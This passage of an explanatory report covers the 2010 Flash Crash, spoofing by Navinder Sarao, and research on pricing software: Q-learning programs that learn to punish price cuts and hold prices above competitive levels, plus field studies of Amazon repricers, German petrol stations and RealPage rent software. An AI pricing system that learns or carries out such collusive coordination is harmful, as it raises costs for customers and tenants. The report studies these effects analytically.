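That last figure is low partly because of the rule itself. If volume doubles in a minute, 9 percent of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5 percent of the current minute's. Total volume is also a poor measure here, because a contract traded ten times is counted ten times. Between 2:32 and 2:45, some investors taking lasting positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while others bought only about 50,000. The sell program sold 35,000 contracts in that time, which was roughly two-fifths of the selling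 and more than the 30,000 shortfall in buying. It was therefore a major source of the selling pressure, but prices might have fallen even without it, because more than half of the waiting buy orders were already gone.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the other side of those trades. It uses records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, and identifies 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the earlier days. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale before they had to sell too. The paper found no significant change during the fall in how their holdings moved with prices from second to second, although the behaviour of slower intermediaries did change.

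The crash did not require any fast-trading program to malfunction. Strict limits on holdings are prudent for each trader, but together they turned one large sale into a long series of resales. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in an early draft that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. The regulators based their account partly on the first version of this research, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

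Kirilenko and colleagues also summarise a dispute about how the program sold. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it harder to say that the program pushed prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

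In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to Fortune (2016), he used a modified program on the day of the crash to place about $200 million of E-mini sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*).

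In a related civil case, Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). He did not admit causing the crash, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed". His admission still weakens CME's defence of its market, because Durkin had said in 2011 that CME's review of that hour found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash.

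### Knowing when to stop

Knight's router had lost its stopping condition, and the sell program would stop only when it had sold its last contract. The fund company could easily have added a minimum price, but it may have had a reason not to. It was selling to protect itself against a falling market, and a program that stopped when prices fell would have left it unprotected when it most wanted the hedge. A cap of 15,000 contracts an hour would have matched the pace of its earlier five-hour sale. With that cap, the company would have carried more risk that afternoon, and much of the benefit would have gone to others, such as small investors whose stop orders sold their shares at the bottom.

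Knight's staff had 45 minutes to stop its router, and they could have disconnected it without understanding the fault. But Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to diagnose it first. The E-mini's last plunge, of 12.75 points, was too fast for anyone to step in. Durkin noted that a blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds, which is most of the time the plunge lasted.

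A fault at one firm can also set off feedback at others. In the 37 stocks where Knight made over half the trades, volume would have more than doubled, and a program at another broker that traded in proportion to volume would have more than doubled its own pace in response.

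## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

In 2010 the sell program and the traders around it drove up each other's volume within minutes. Pricing programs that learn from reward also respond to one another, but over hundreds of thousands of rounds. In simulations, their prices often settle well above the competitive price. Economists disagree about why this happens and whether real firms' software could reach such prices quickly enough to be useful.

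### The Q-learning update

After every round, a Q-learning program uses the profit it has just earned to correct one entry in its table of estimates:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation the program was in, *a* is the price it charged, π is the profit it earned, and *s′* is the situation that followed. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimate of the total profit from charging *a* in situation *s*, in that round and afterwards. The term with "max" is the highest estimate in the table for the new situation, which serves as the current estimate of what the program can earn from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives later profit less weight. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

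Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the highest estimate for the new situation is 6. With δ = 0.95, the new evidence is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6. With α = 0.15, the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15, and no other entry in the table changes.

Calvano and colleagues had the programs try random prices less often over time, setting the probability of a random choice in round *t* to *e*^(−β*t*). With β at 0.000004, the value they examined most closely, about 14 percent of choices are still random after 500,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

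A single program using Q-learning in an unchanging environment is guaranteed in theory to find the best strategy eventually, given enough testing. The guarantee does not hold when two programs learn at once, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### The market and the temptation to undercut

The market in the main experiment has two sellers with slightly different products. Each product costs 1 to supply, and seller *i*'s share of the buyers is

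$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who purchase neither product. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller number would make buyers quicker to switch to the cheaper one. Researchers have since put many other kinds of software into this market, including language models.

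The formula gives the following prices and profits per round.

| | Price | Share of buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 47% each | 0.223 each |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36% each | 0.338 each |
| One seller undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 62% | 0.412 |
| Its rival, still at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 22% | 0.201 |

A seller at the monopoly price can therefore gain 0.074 in one round by cutting its price to 1.662, the most profitable cut available. If the rival responds and both charge the competitive price for one round before returning to the monopoly price, the first seller loses 0.338 − 0.223, or about 0.115. This loss comes a round later, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it counts as 0.109. That is more than the 0.074 gain, so a single round of competitive pricing is enough to deter the cut.

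Whether the threat of retaliation deters a firm from cutting its price depends on how much it values future profits. If the rival would respond with one round of competitive pricing, the firm is deterred only if its discount factor is above about 0.65. A factor of about 0.39 is enough if the rival would never return to the monopoly price.

A Q-learning program can learn such a threat without representing a rival. Its estimate for the price cut is the immediate profit of 0.412 plus 0.95 times the best estimate for the situation that follows. If the rival usually responds to cuts by lowering its price, that later estimate falls. Once it is more than 0.078 below the estimate for staying at the monopoly price, the program estimates that the cut is worth less than staying.

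### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 values of β, running 1,000 sessions for each. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. A session ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after 400,000 to several million rounds.

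The average profit-gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid, and 0.85 at the setting the paper examines in detail (α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004). In 28 percent of sessions, both programs charged the same price in every round. In 37 percent, they charged two different but constant prices. In the rest, their prices repeated in a cycle, usually of two rounds.

In about half of these sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's in the situations that actually arose. In the others the programs came close, and on average a program gave up only 0.2 percent of the profit it could have earned. Prices were therefore not high because the programs were bad at making money. However, their strategies were rarely the best possible in all 225 situations, which include those that arise only after something unusual has happened.

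To find out what was holding prices up, the researchers forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for one round. The other program, responding as it had learned to, lowered its own price in the next round. After a few rounds of low prices, both programs raised their prices in steps. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In over 95 percent of cases, the cut lost money overall.

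In a typical case, both programs start at a price of 1.78 and earn about 0.32 each. The researchers force one to cut its price to 1.58, which earns it an extra 0.03 in that round. In the next round, both charge roughly 1.54 and earn about 0.25. That round alone costs the program that cut its price 0.07, more than twice what it gained, and prices take several more rounds to recover. The punishment makes the cut unprofitable even though prices never fall to the competitive level.

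After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the level of that cut. Calvano and colleagues point out that a system that was only returning to its earlier prices would not do this. They also never saw the permanent price war that textbook models of collusion often assume. If the programs had responded to any cut with a permanent price war, one would have started the first time either program tested a low price at random.

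If punishment sustains the high prices, they should disappear when punishment is impossible or doesn't matter, and they mostly did. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and their index was only slightly above 0.12, the score that rounding up the competitive price can produce on its own. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the index dropped to 0.16. It rose slightly at still lower values, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning.

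Other changes to the market weakened the result without removing it, as Calvano and colleagues report:

| Change to the main market | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
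| Price list extended down to just below cost | above 0.60 |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Random entry weakened the punishments most. They became mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable, so threats explain less of the remaining profit in that market. The researchers tried these changes one at a time. A real market would combine several of them, and it might also have cost shocks that only one seller knows about. A rival would then have to work out whether a lower price was an attempt to win customers or a response to a cheaper supplier.

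Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original Fortran program into Python and reran the experiment. He found the same range of profit gains, 70 to 90 percent, and the same price war followed by recovery, so a programming error in the original is unlikely to explain the results. Because he kept the same market and learning method, his replication cannot show how much the results depend on either.

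The order in which programs set prices can affect what they learn. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), two Q-learning programs took turns setting prices instead of setting them at the same time. They learned collusive strategies when they had only a few prices to choose from. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly settled into cycles in which prices rose and fell but stayed above the competitive level on average.

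### High prices without any threat

Economists normally use "collusion" to mean high prices sustained by the threat of punishment, not high prices that last because pricing programs have missed a profitable cut. Calvano and colleagues suspected that the programs in an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak had made this kind of mistake. Those Q-learning programs, which chose quantities instead of prices, restricted output and so raised prices even when they had no memory and ignored the future, and therefore could not punish each other. They restricted output more under those conditions than when punishment was possible.

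Werner's market of sixty buyers, who will pay up to 4, shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose each seller's program has no memory of past prices and keeps one estimate per price, which is what it earned the last time it charged that price. Both programs start with very high estimates for every price, always charge the price with the highest estimate, and choose the lowest price when there is a tie. They therefore both try 1 and each earn 30, then 2 for 60, 3 for 90, 4 for 120, and 5 for nothing, because nobody buys at that price. From then on, both charge 4, the monopoly price. A seller that dropped to 3 would earn 180, but its estimate for that price is 90 because its rival also charged 3 the only time it tried it.

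The price in this example stays high because the two programs ran identical experiments at identical times, not because anything deters a price cut. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes a similar result by Hansen, Misra and Pai, who studied a program that favours prices with high past profits but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. When two sellers use this program and demand has no random variation, their programs become synchronised after two rounds. Later work by Douglas and co-authors extended this to every program of the same broad type, as long as both sellers use the same one and it makes no random choices. The result needs all of those conditions. If one seller in the sixty-buyer market happened to charge 3 on its own, it would earn 180 and the price would start to fall.

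Asker, Fershtman and Pakes looked instead at what the program learns from each round. Ordinary Q-learning, which they call asynchronous learning, corrects only the entry for the price the program charged. In synchronous learning, the program also works out what its other prices would have earned in the same round and corrects those entries too. In the sixty-buyer market, a program that did this after a round at 4 would raise its estimate for 3 to 180 and cut its price. The cuts would continue down to 2, where undercutting no longer raises profit. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the finding by saying that high prices depend strongly on the learning method and that synchronous learning tends to bring prices closer to the competitive level. Synchronous learning requires a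 seller to know a good deal about its demand, since otherwise it can't calculate the profit from a price it didn't charge.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the important difference was how the programs explore. A program explores mechanically if it tries prices only because its estimates lead it to, as in the sixty-buyer example. They maintain that programs that correct one entry at a time do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. The experiment without memory supports them. Its programs also corrected one entry at a time, but they tested prices at random and ended close to the competitive price.

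Random tests do not always rule out the other explanation. Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learners that test actions at random in a game with two actions, one cooperative and one not. According to Baek and colleagues, they showed that the two programs' estimates can become coupled if learning is slow enough. The programs then tend to change their behaviour together, so each program's estimate of the value of a high price comes mostly from rounds in which its rival also charged one. The coupling can disappear at other learning rates.

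According to Deng and colleagues, Abada and co-authors argued that too little exploration was a key driver of the collusion in the 2020 experiment. The results across the grid of settings give this only limited support. Profit gains tended to be largest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly, although the gains fell when either was pushed too far. More exploration also made it more common for both programs to be playing a best reply. But exploration eventually dies out at every setting, so the results can't show whether the punishments would last between programs that never stop exploring.

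The reason a program keeps its price high also affects how long high prices are likely to last. If a seller's program has not found a profitable price cut that exists, a competitor with better software can take the seller's customers, so the seller has a reason to replace the program. If the program keeps its price high because a cut would start a price war, better software would not find a profitable cut either.

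A related dispute is over what counts as collusion. Arunachaleswaran and co-authors considered a seller whose program learns to do about as well over time as the best fixed price would have done. They showed that if the other seller makes as much money as it can against that program, prices end up above the competitive level, even though neither seller threatens the other. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) accepts that the outcome is not competitive but objects to the word "collusion", because collusion requires both sides to take part and one seller here is only responding sensibly to the prices it meets.

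### Demand models that leave out the rival

A program that leaves its rival out of its demand model can overestimate its customers' tolerance for high prices. The effect on prices can be calculated for the earlier market, in which each firm's cost is 40 and it sells 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. The competitive price is 60 and the monopoly price is 70.

If the rival's price moves independently, the program correctly estimates that it loses 2 sales for each 1 it adds to its price. If the rival's price has tended to rise by 0.5 whenever the firm's own price rose by 1, the rival's increase sends some customers back, and the program estimates a loss of only 1.5 sales. When both sellers make the same mistake, prices settle where each program sees no reason to change:

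| Typical change in the rival's price when own price rises by 1 | Estimated loss of sales | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 57 |
| 0 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 |

If the two prices have always moved together, each program ends up charging exactly the monopoly price, but if they have tended to move in opposite directions, the programs end up charging less than the competitive price. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that programs like these can settle below, at or above the competitive price. For each target price, they constructed a short price history that would keep the market there. This shows which prices can last, but not which ones sellers are likely to reach.

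Baek and colleagues addressed that question with a model in which each seller first charges random prices for a while, independently of its rivals. Each seller then refits its line every round and charges the price that looks best. They proved that prices end above the competitive level whenever the sellers' average starting prices were similar enough and either all above or all below that level. With two sellers, this condition holds for at least a quarter of all possible combinations of average starting prices.

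The correlation between prices arises by itself. Suppose both firms in the example have been charging about 50. Each program calculates that it should charge more, so both prices rise over the same weeks. Each firm loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone, so its program underestimates how sensitive customers are to price and raises the price again. Baek and colleagues show that this joint movement does not fade as more data come in. If the firms vary their starting prices very little and continue for long enough, those that start at 50 end at the monopoly price of 70, and those that start at 65, between the two benchmarks, stay there.

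These exact results require identical sellers and straight-line demand. Baek and colleagues also simulated the programs in a model of the Greater Boston rental market, with different kinds of flats and tenants and curved demand. High prices appeared there too, and quickly. The simulation did not test whether any Boston landlord uses software of this kind.

Baek and colleagues' sellers stop testing prices after the opening phase, whereas those in Wu and Zeevi's model keep testing heavily. This continued testing prevents high prices because it breaks the correlation between the sellers' prices. When two sellers both ignore their rivals, the one that varies its price far more learns its own demand well, while the other keeps losing revenue. Each therefore has an incentive to test more than the other. As a result, prices reach the competitive level, but both sellers earn less than the competitive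 profit because so many of their prices are experiments.

Wu and Zeevi find that tracking rivals' prices gives a seller an advantage whatever the other sellers do. However, they compare long-run revenue, and a single seller whose model tracks rivals' prices makes their whole market competitive. If two sellers had stopped testing prices and drifted close to the monopoly price, both would eventually earn less if either switched to that model. A manager who looked only at the firm's profits would have no reason to suspect a fault in the software.

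### Training time, tuning and realism

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) is the most direct criticism of the Q-learning results. It accepts that the programs can reach collusive strategies in a simulation, but argues that no firm would wait for this to happen, and that it happens only if competitors set up their software in the same way.

The average training time at the middle of the grid is 850,000 rounds, or 97 years if a round lasts an hour. Den Boer and colleagues add that this timescale is irrelevant to the firm's own objective. The program uses a discount factor of 0.95 per round, so profit 24 rounds away counts for less than a third of its full value, and profit 500 rounds away counts for practically nothing. A firm with those preferences would not accept hundreds of thousands of rounds of experiments to earn collusive profits at the end.

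Calvano and colleagues raised the problem of speed themselves, noting that profits begin to rise well before training is complete and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired each trained program with one that had trained with a different partner. The average index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then climbed again, with profits settling somewhat below their original level. The new pairs finished learning in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds, though at one round an hour even a tenth would take almost ten years.

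*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a faster, more modern learner, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It replaces the table with two neural networks, one that estimates the value of each price and one that chooses prices. What it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it experiments more where it is less certain. It can reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years at one round an hour. That is still longer than the couple of years it took for margins to rise at German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software.

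Frick's programs were less reliable than Q-learners. In 36 percent of cases, the learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut would have raised profit, but typically by only a few hundredths of a percent. A gain that small would be easy to miss in real sales data, so prices might stay high for some time even without a punishment that made cuts unprofitable. Frick kept the original market's identical sellers and steady demand, so his result addresses the objection about time but not the one about realism.

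Other modern methods have produced more competition. Deng and colleagues compared Q-learning with two methods based on neural networks, DQN and PPO, in three markets. DQN and PPO generally settled closer to the competitive price than Q-learning did. When either faced a Q-learning program that had already finished training, it soon earned more than the Q-learning program. Prices were also less likely to stay high when a DQN program competed with a PPO program than when both sellers used the same method. Together with Frick's results, this suggests that greater sophistication does not by itself raise or lower prices.

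Deng and colleagues' findings support another part of the critique. Den Boer and colleagues point out that in the standard experiments all sellers use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. The first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried earned more, so a firm free to choose its software would probably choose that rule. They therefore argue that so much uniformity points to an explicit cartel agreement. Calvano and colleagues had found very little room to exploit their trained programs, but they measured each program against the partner it had trained with.

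The settings do not need careful tuning, since all 10,000 combinations of learning rate and β produced high profits. The critique is stronger on the point that both sellers use the same combination. But this could happen without an agreement if competing shops bought the same product from one vendor and kept its default settings. Wu and Zeevi also cite Cao and Hu (2026), in which sellers who share an AI model arrive at high prices because the model makes their prices move together.

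Den Boer and colleagues conclude that it "remains to be seen" whether independent programs could learn to collude in practice. They advise competition authorities to focus for now on software that carries out a cartel agreement or that somebody designed to collude.

None of these simulations compares software with the people it replaces, who can also learn to avoid price wars. Werner made that comparison by having human subjects and trained Q-learning programs set prices in his market of sixty buyers. The most successful programs had learned a simple strategy called "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice that has worked and changes one that has not. With two sellers, prices were highest when both were programs, and a program facing a person produced about the same prices as two people. With three sellers, a market with one program and two people was more competitive than a market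 with only people. Prices could rise above those in the all-human market when most of the sellers were programs, especially if the people were inexperienced.

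## Pricing software in real markets

Many of the programs that set prices for real customers are much simpler than the Q-learners in simulations. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report on tools that look for the price most likely to win a seller a prominent place on Amazon. Other tools follow a fixed rule, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent.

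### Two rules and a $23 million book

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking over $1 million for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. The Register (2011) quotes his explanation. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

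$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At that rate, the price of a $40 book passes $23 million in 56 days. Under the two rules, the price keeps changing unless it is zero. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and lowered it.

Both rules probably had a sensible purpose. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. He thought bordeebook had no copy and charged more because it would have to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it. The price rose because the two programs reacted to each other. Neither program learned or was designed to maximise profit, and a maximum price in either one would have stopped the rise. This error was easy to spot, but a price that settles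 5 percent too high attracts no attention, so economists have to look for it in large sets of price records.

### Fast and slow retailers

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, early in the morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

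Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones by comparing weeks when a weekly retailer changed a product's price with weeks when it didn't. In the 72 hours after a change, the two fast retailers changed their prices for the same product 13 and 34 percent more often than usual. The fast retailers were also cheaper. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

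Both firms' prices can rise when one can change its price faster than the other. In the earlier market, each firm's cost is 40 and it sells 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both firms set prices at the same moment, each charges 60 and earns 800. If instead one firm can change its price only on Sundays and the other can respond within the hour, the fast firm's most profitable reply to a price *p* is (180 + *p*)/4. Because a lower price would bring the rival's price down too, the slow firm does best by charging about 61.4, and the fast firm replies with about 60.4. The slow firm earns 804 and the fast one 829.

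Both firms earn more than 800, and neither has threatened the other. The slow firm would earn slightly less if it bought software as fast as its rival's. Brown and MacKay likewise conclude that firms will tend to choose different speeds.

They estimate that this raises average prices in the allergy-drug market by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. These figures come from comparing actual prices with those that a model fitted to the market predicts if all five retailers set prices at the same time. Nobody observed the market before and after the software arrived. The price gaps between retailers could also have other causes, such as customers' loyalty to a familiar pharmacy.

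Copying a rival's price can raise prices more than choosing the best reply to it. If the fast firm's software always matches the slow firm's price *p*, the slow firm sells 100 − *p*, and its best choice is 70, the monopoly price. The fast firm could earn more for a while by dropping to 62.5, so the high price lasts only if the firm keeps the matching rule. Software makes that more likely, because firms rewrite a pricing program less often than the program changes prices.

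Some field evidence on price matching comes from Germany, where in 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card holders the lowest petrol price among the ten nearest stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies which found that average prices rose very soon afterwards.

Brown and MacKay have since developed a theory in which one firm does this deliberately. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, a firm with fast software commits to a fixed rule that makes a high price the rival's best option, even if the rival cares only about today's profit. Customers can be worse off than under full collusion. In an interview for WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (2026), MacKay said the research had not covered which companies use the practice.

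### Undercutting and resetting

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that when sellers on Amazon started using repricing tools, they cut their own prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. These lower prices are good for customers and the opposite of what the Q-learning simulations would suggest.

Sellers were less happy with the price wars, and the companies that make the tools developed "resetting" strategies to end them. Suppose two sellers undercut each other by a cent at a time until both reach their minimum of $8. One night, the first seller's tool raises its price to $12. The second seller's tool still follows its rule of undercutting by a cent, so it moves to $11.99. The two then undercut each other back down towards $8, and the next reset begins the cycle again. The second seller has not agreed to anything and may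 not know that resetting exists.

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that resetting eventually raised competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent. An increase of that size would return prices to about their original level in a market where they had fallen by 9.67 percent (0.9033 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006). The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different groups of products.

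Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a full cycle will equal the monopoly price, but cycles were still rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool. If more sellers turned resetting on, prices could rise a good deal further even if the software did not improve.

### Petrol stations that adopted together

German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute, so researchers and each station's software can see almost every price. Assad and colleagues (2024) used records from about 16,000 stations, covering 2016 to 2018, to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In the final version of their paper, they report that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

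No public list of adopters exists, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four signs: how many times a day a station changes its price, how quickly it responds to competitors, and how strongly it reacts to crude-oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, a statistical test identifies the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counts as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fall within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, most of them in the summer of 2017.

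Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as a keener manager. To reduce this problem, the study predicts each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that adopted. A brand's headquarters often helps to pay for new technology, and its decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station. The study estimates that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. In areas where all two or three stations adopted, margins rose by almost 40 percent relative to areas where none did. The 2021 draft estimated that average prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or about €2 on a 50-litre tank, in areas with two stations where both had adopted.

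After all the local stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Their response to price increases did not change. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the software gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Brown and MacKay point out that fast, fixed rules at both stations might also explain why joint adoption mattered. The delay supports the learning explanation, although owners may have needed months to trust the software.

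It is uncertain which pricing software the stations used. A trade magazine named a2i Systems, a Danish company, as a supplier in Germany from the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there. In a published description of a2i's program, a neural network predicts results from a station's own prices, its competitors' prices, traffic and other data, and the program then sets prices to meet the owner's goal. The description does not mention the kind of price experiments that a Q-learner relies on. No one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations bought from the same vendor.

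Another weakness is that the study uses a quick response to competitors as one sign of adoption, when that behaviour can itself soften competition. If some brands told their stations in 2017 to follow rivals more closely, the method might count those stations as adopters even if staff still chose the prices. Using brand-level adoption would not remove the error, because headquarters would have given the order.

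The results also changed between versions. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters, and found an average margin increase of 9 percent. The effect of joint adoption hardly changed, at 38 percent in the draft and almost 40 percent in the later version. Random errors in identifying adopters would tend to hide such an effect rather than create it. Records of the software each station used, like those Friberg had for Sweden, would be the best check.

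### Landlords with the same software

Petrol stations can see one another's prices but not their sales, whereas the rental software sold by the American company RealPage could draw on more private information. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, which relies on investigative reporting, RealPage's YieldStar program collected occupancy rates, lease renewals, discounts, seasonal trends and the rents charged by other landlords who used it. It then recommended a rent for each flat.

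The White House study *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) estimated that landlords used a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four American rentals in multifamily buildings. RealPage had bought its main competitor's product, LRO, in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) put RealPage's share of the market for rent-pricing software above 80 percent.

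Calder-Wang and Kim matched the dates when management companies adopted the software with rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. The researchers then asked whether each landlord was maximising its own profit or whether users of the same software were setting rents as if they were one firm.

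The researchers could not see the landlords' costs, so they used a model to estimate how many tenants a building loses to others when its rent goes up. From this they calculated the markup a landlord would choose when acting alone, and the larger markup it would choose if it also counted the profits of other users of the software. A statistical test of how well the two theories fit the data favoured the second, joint profit maximisation. The extra markup averaged $25 a month on 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year. The result depends on the model of demand and on what the researchers assume about how landlords without the software set rents.

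The Council's own estimate is much higher. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* gives it as $70 a month in buildings that use the software, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) takes two numbers from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so the estimate is not independent evidence of coordination. Both numbers measure how demand responds to rent. If a single building raises its rent by 1 percent, demand for its flats falls by 4.79 percent, but if all buildings do so, demand falls by only 1.93 percent.

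The Council chose a figure between these two based on the software's share of rental flats. With a share of one quarter, the figure is about 4.1 percent. If costs stay the same, the standard formula for a profit-maximising price then gives rents about 5 percent higher. Because this calculation assumes that all users of the software act together, the $70 is an estimate of what coordination would cost, not evidence that it happened.

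Even the $25 may not all come from coordination. Landlords who can see more of the market may change their rents even if each pursues only its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, set out a method for separating this information effect from collusion in RealPage's case. The gain from coordination should also be small when buildings are nearly full, because a landlord with few empty flats cannot take many tenants from a neighbour anyway.

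### Following demand or softening competition

*The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the landlords' trade association AAMD, argues that landlords' pricing software recommends higher rents when flats are let quickly and lower rents when they stand empty, so managers need less trial and error. Software that works this way could raise profits without weakening competition.

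The two-firm market can show where the explanations differ. Suppose demand varies, so that each firm sells 80, 100 or 120 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. The cost is still 40.

| Demand | Manager who never changes the price | Software at each firm acting alone | Software maximising joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (80) | 60 | 53 | 60 |
| Normal (100) | 60 | 60 | 70 |
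| Strong (120) | 60 | 67 | 80 |

Pricing software raises and lowers prices with demand whether it acts alone or coordinates with other firms' software, so a quick price cut in a slump does not rule out coordination. The average price over good and bad times is better evidence, because it stays at 60 if each firm's software acts alone and rises to 70 if the software coordinates.

Calder-Wang and Kim found that software users charged less than other landlords in downturns. This is hard to reconcile with full coordination, which in this example never takes the price below 60. It is still compatible with a small coordinated markup, because the ordinary response to weak demand could outweigh $25. An earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* adds that in recoveries, cities with more users of the software had higher rents and more empty flats. This doesn't establish coordination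 either, because a landlord who had been letting flats too cheaply would also raise rents and accept more vacancies once the software revealed the mistake.

The petrol results are harder to explain by better forecasting alone. If the software only helped stations follow demand, a station with no local competitors should have gained too, and a station's gain should not have depended on what its neighbour bought. The draft did find that the highest prices fell at stations without competitors, which fits this benign explanation.

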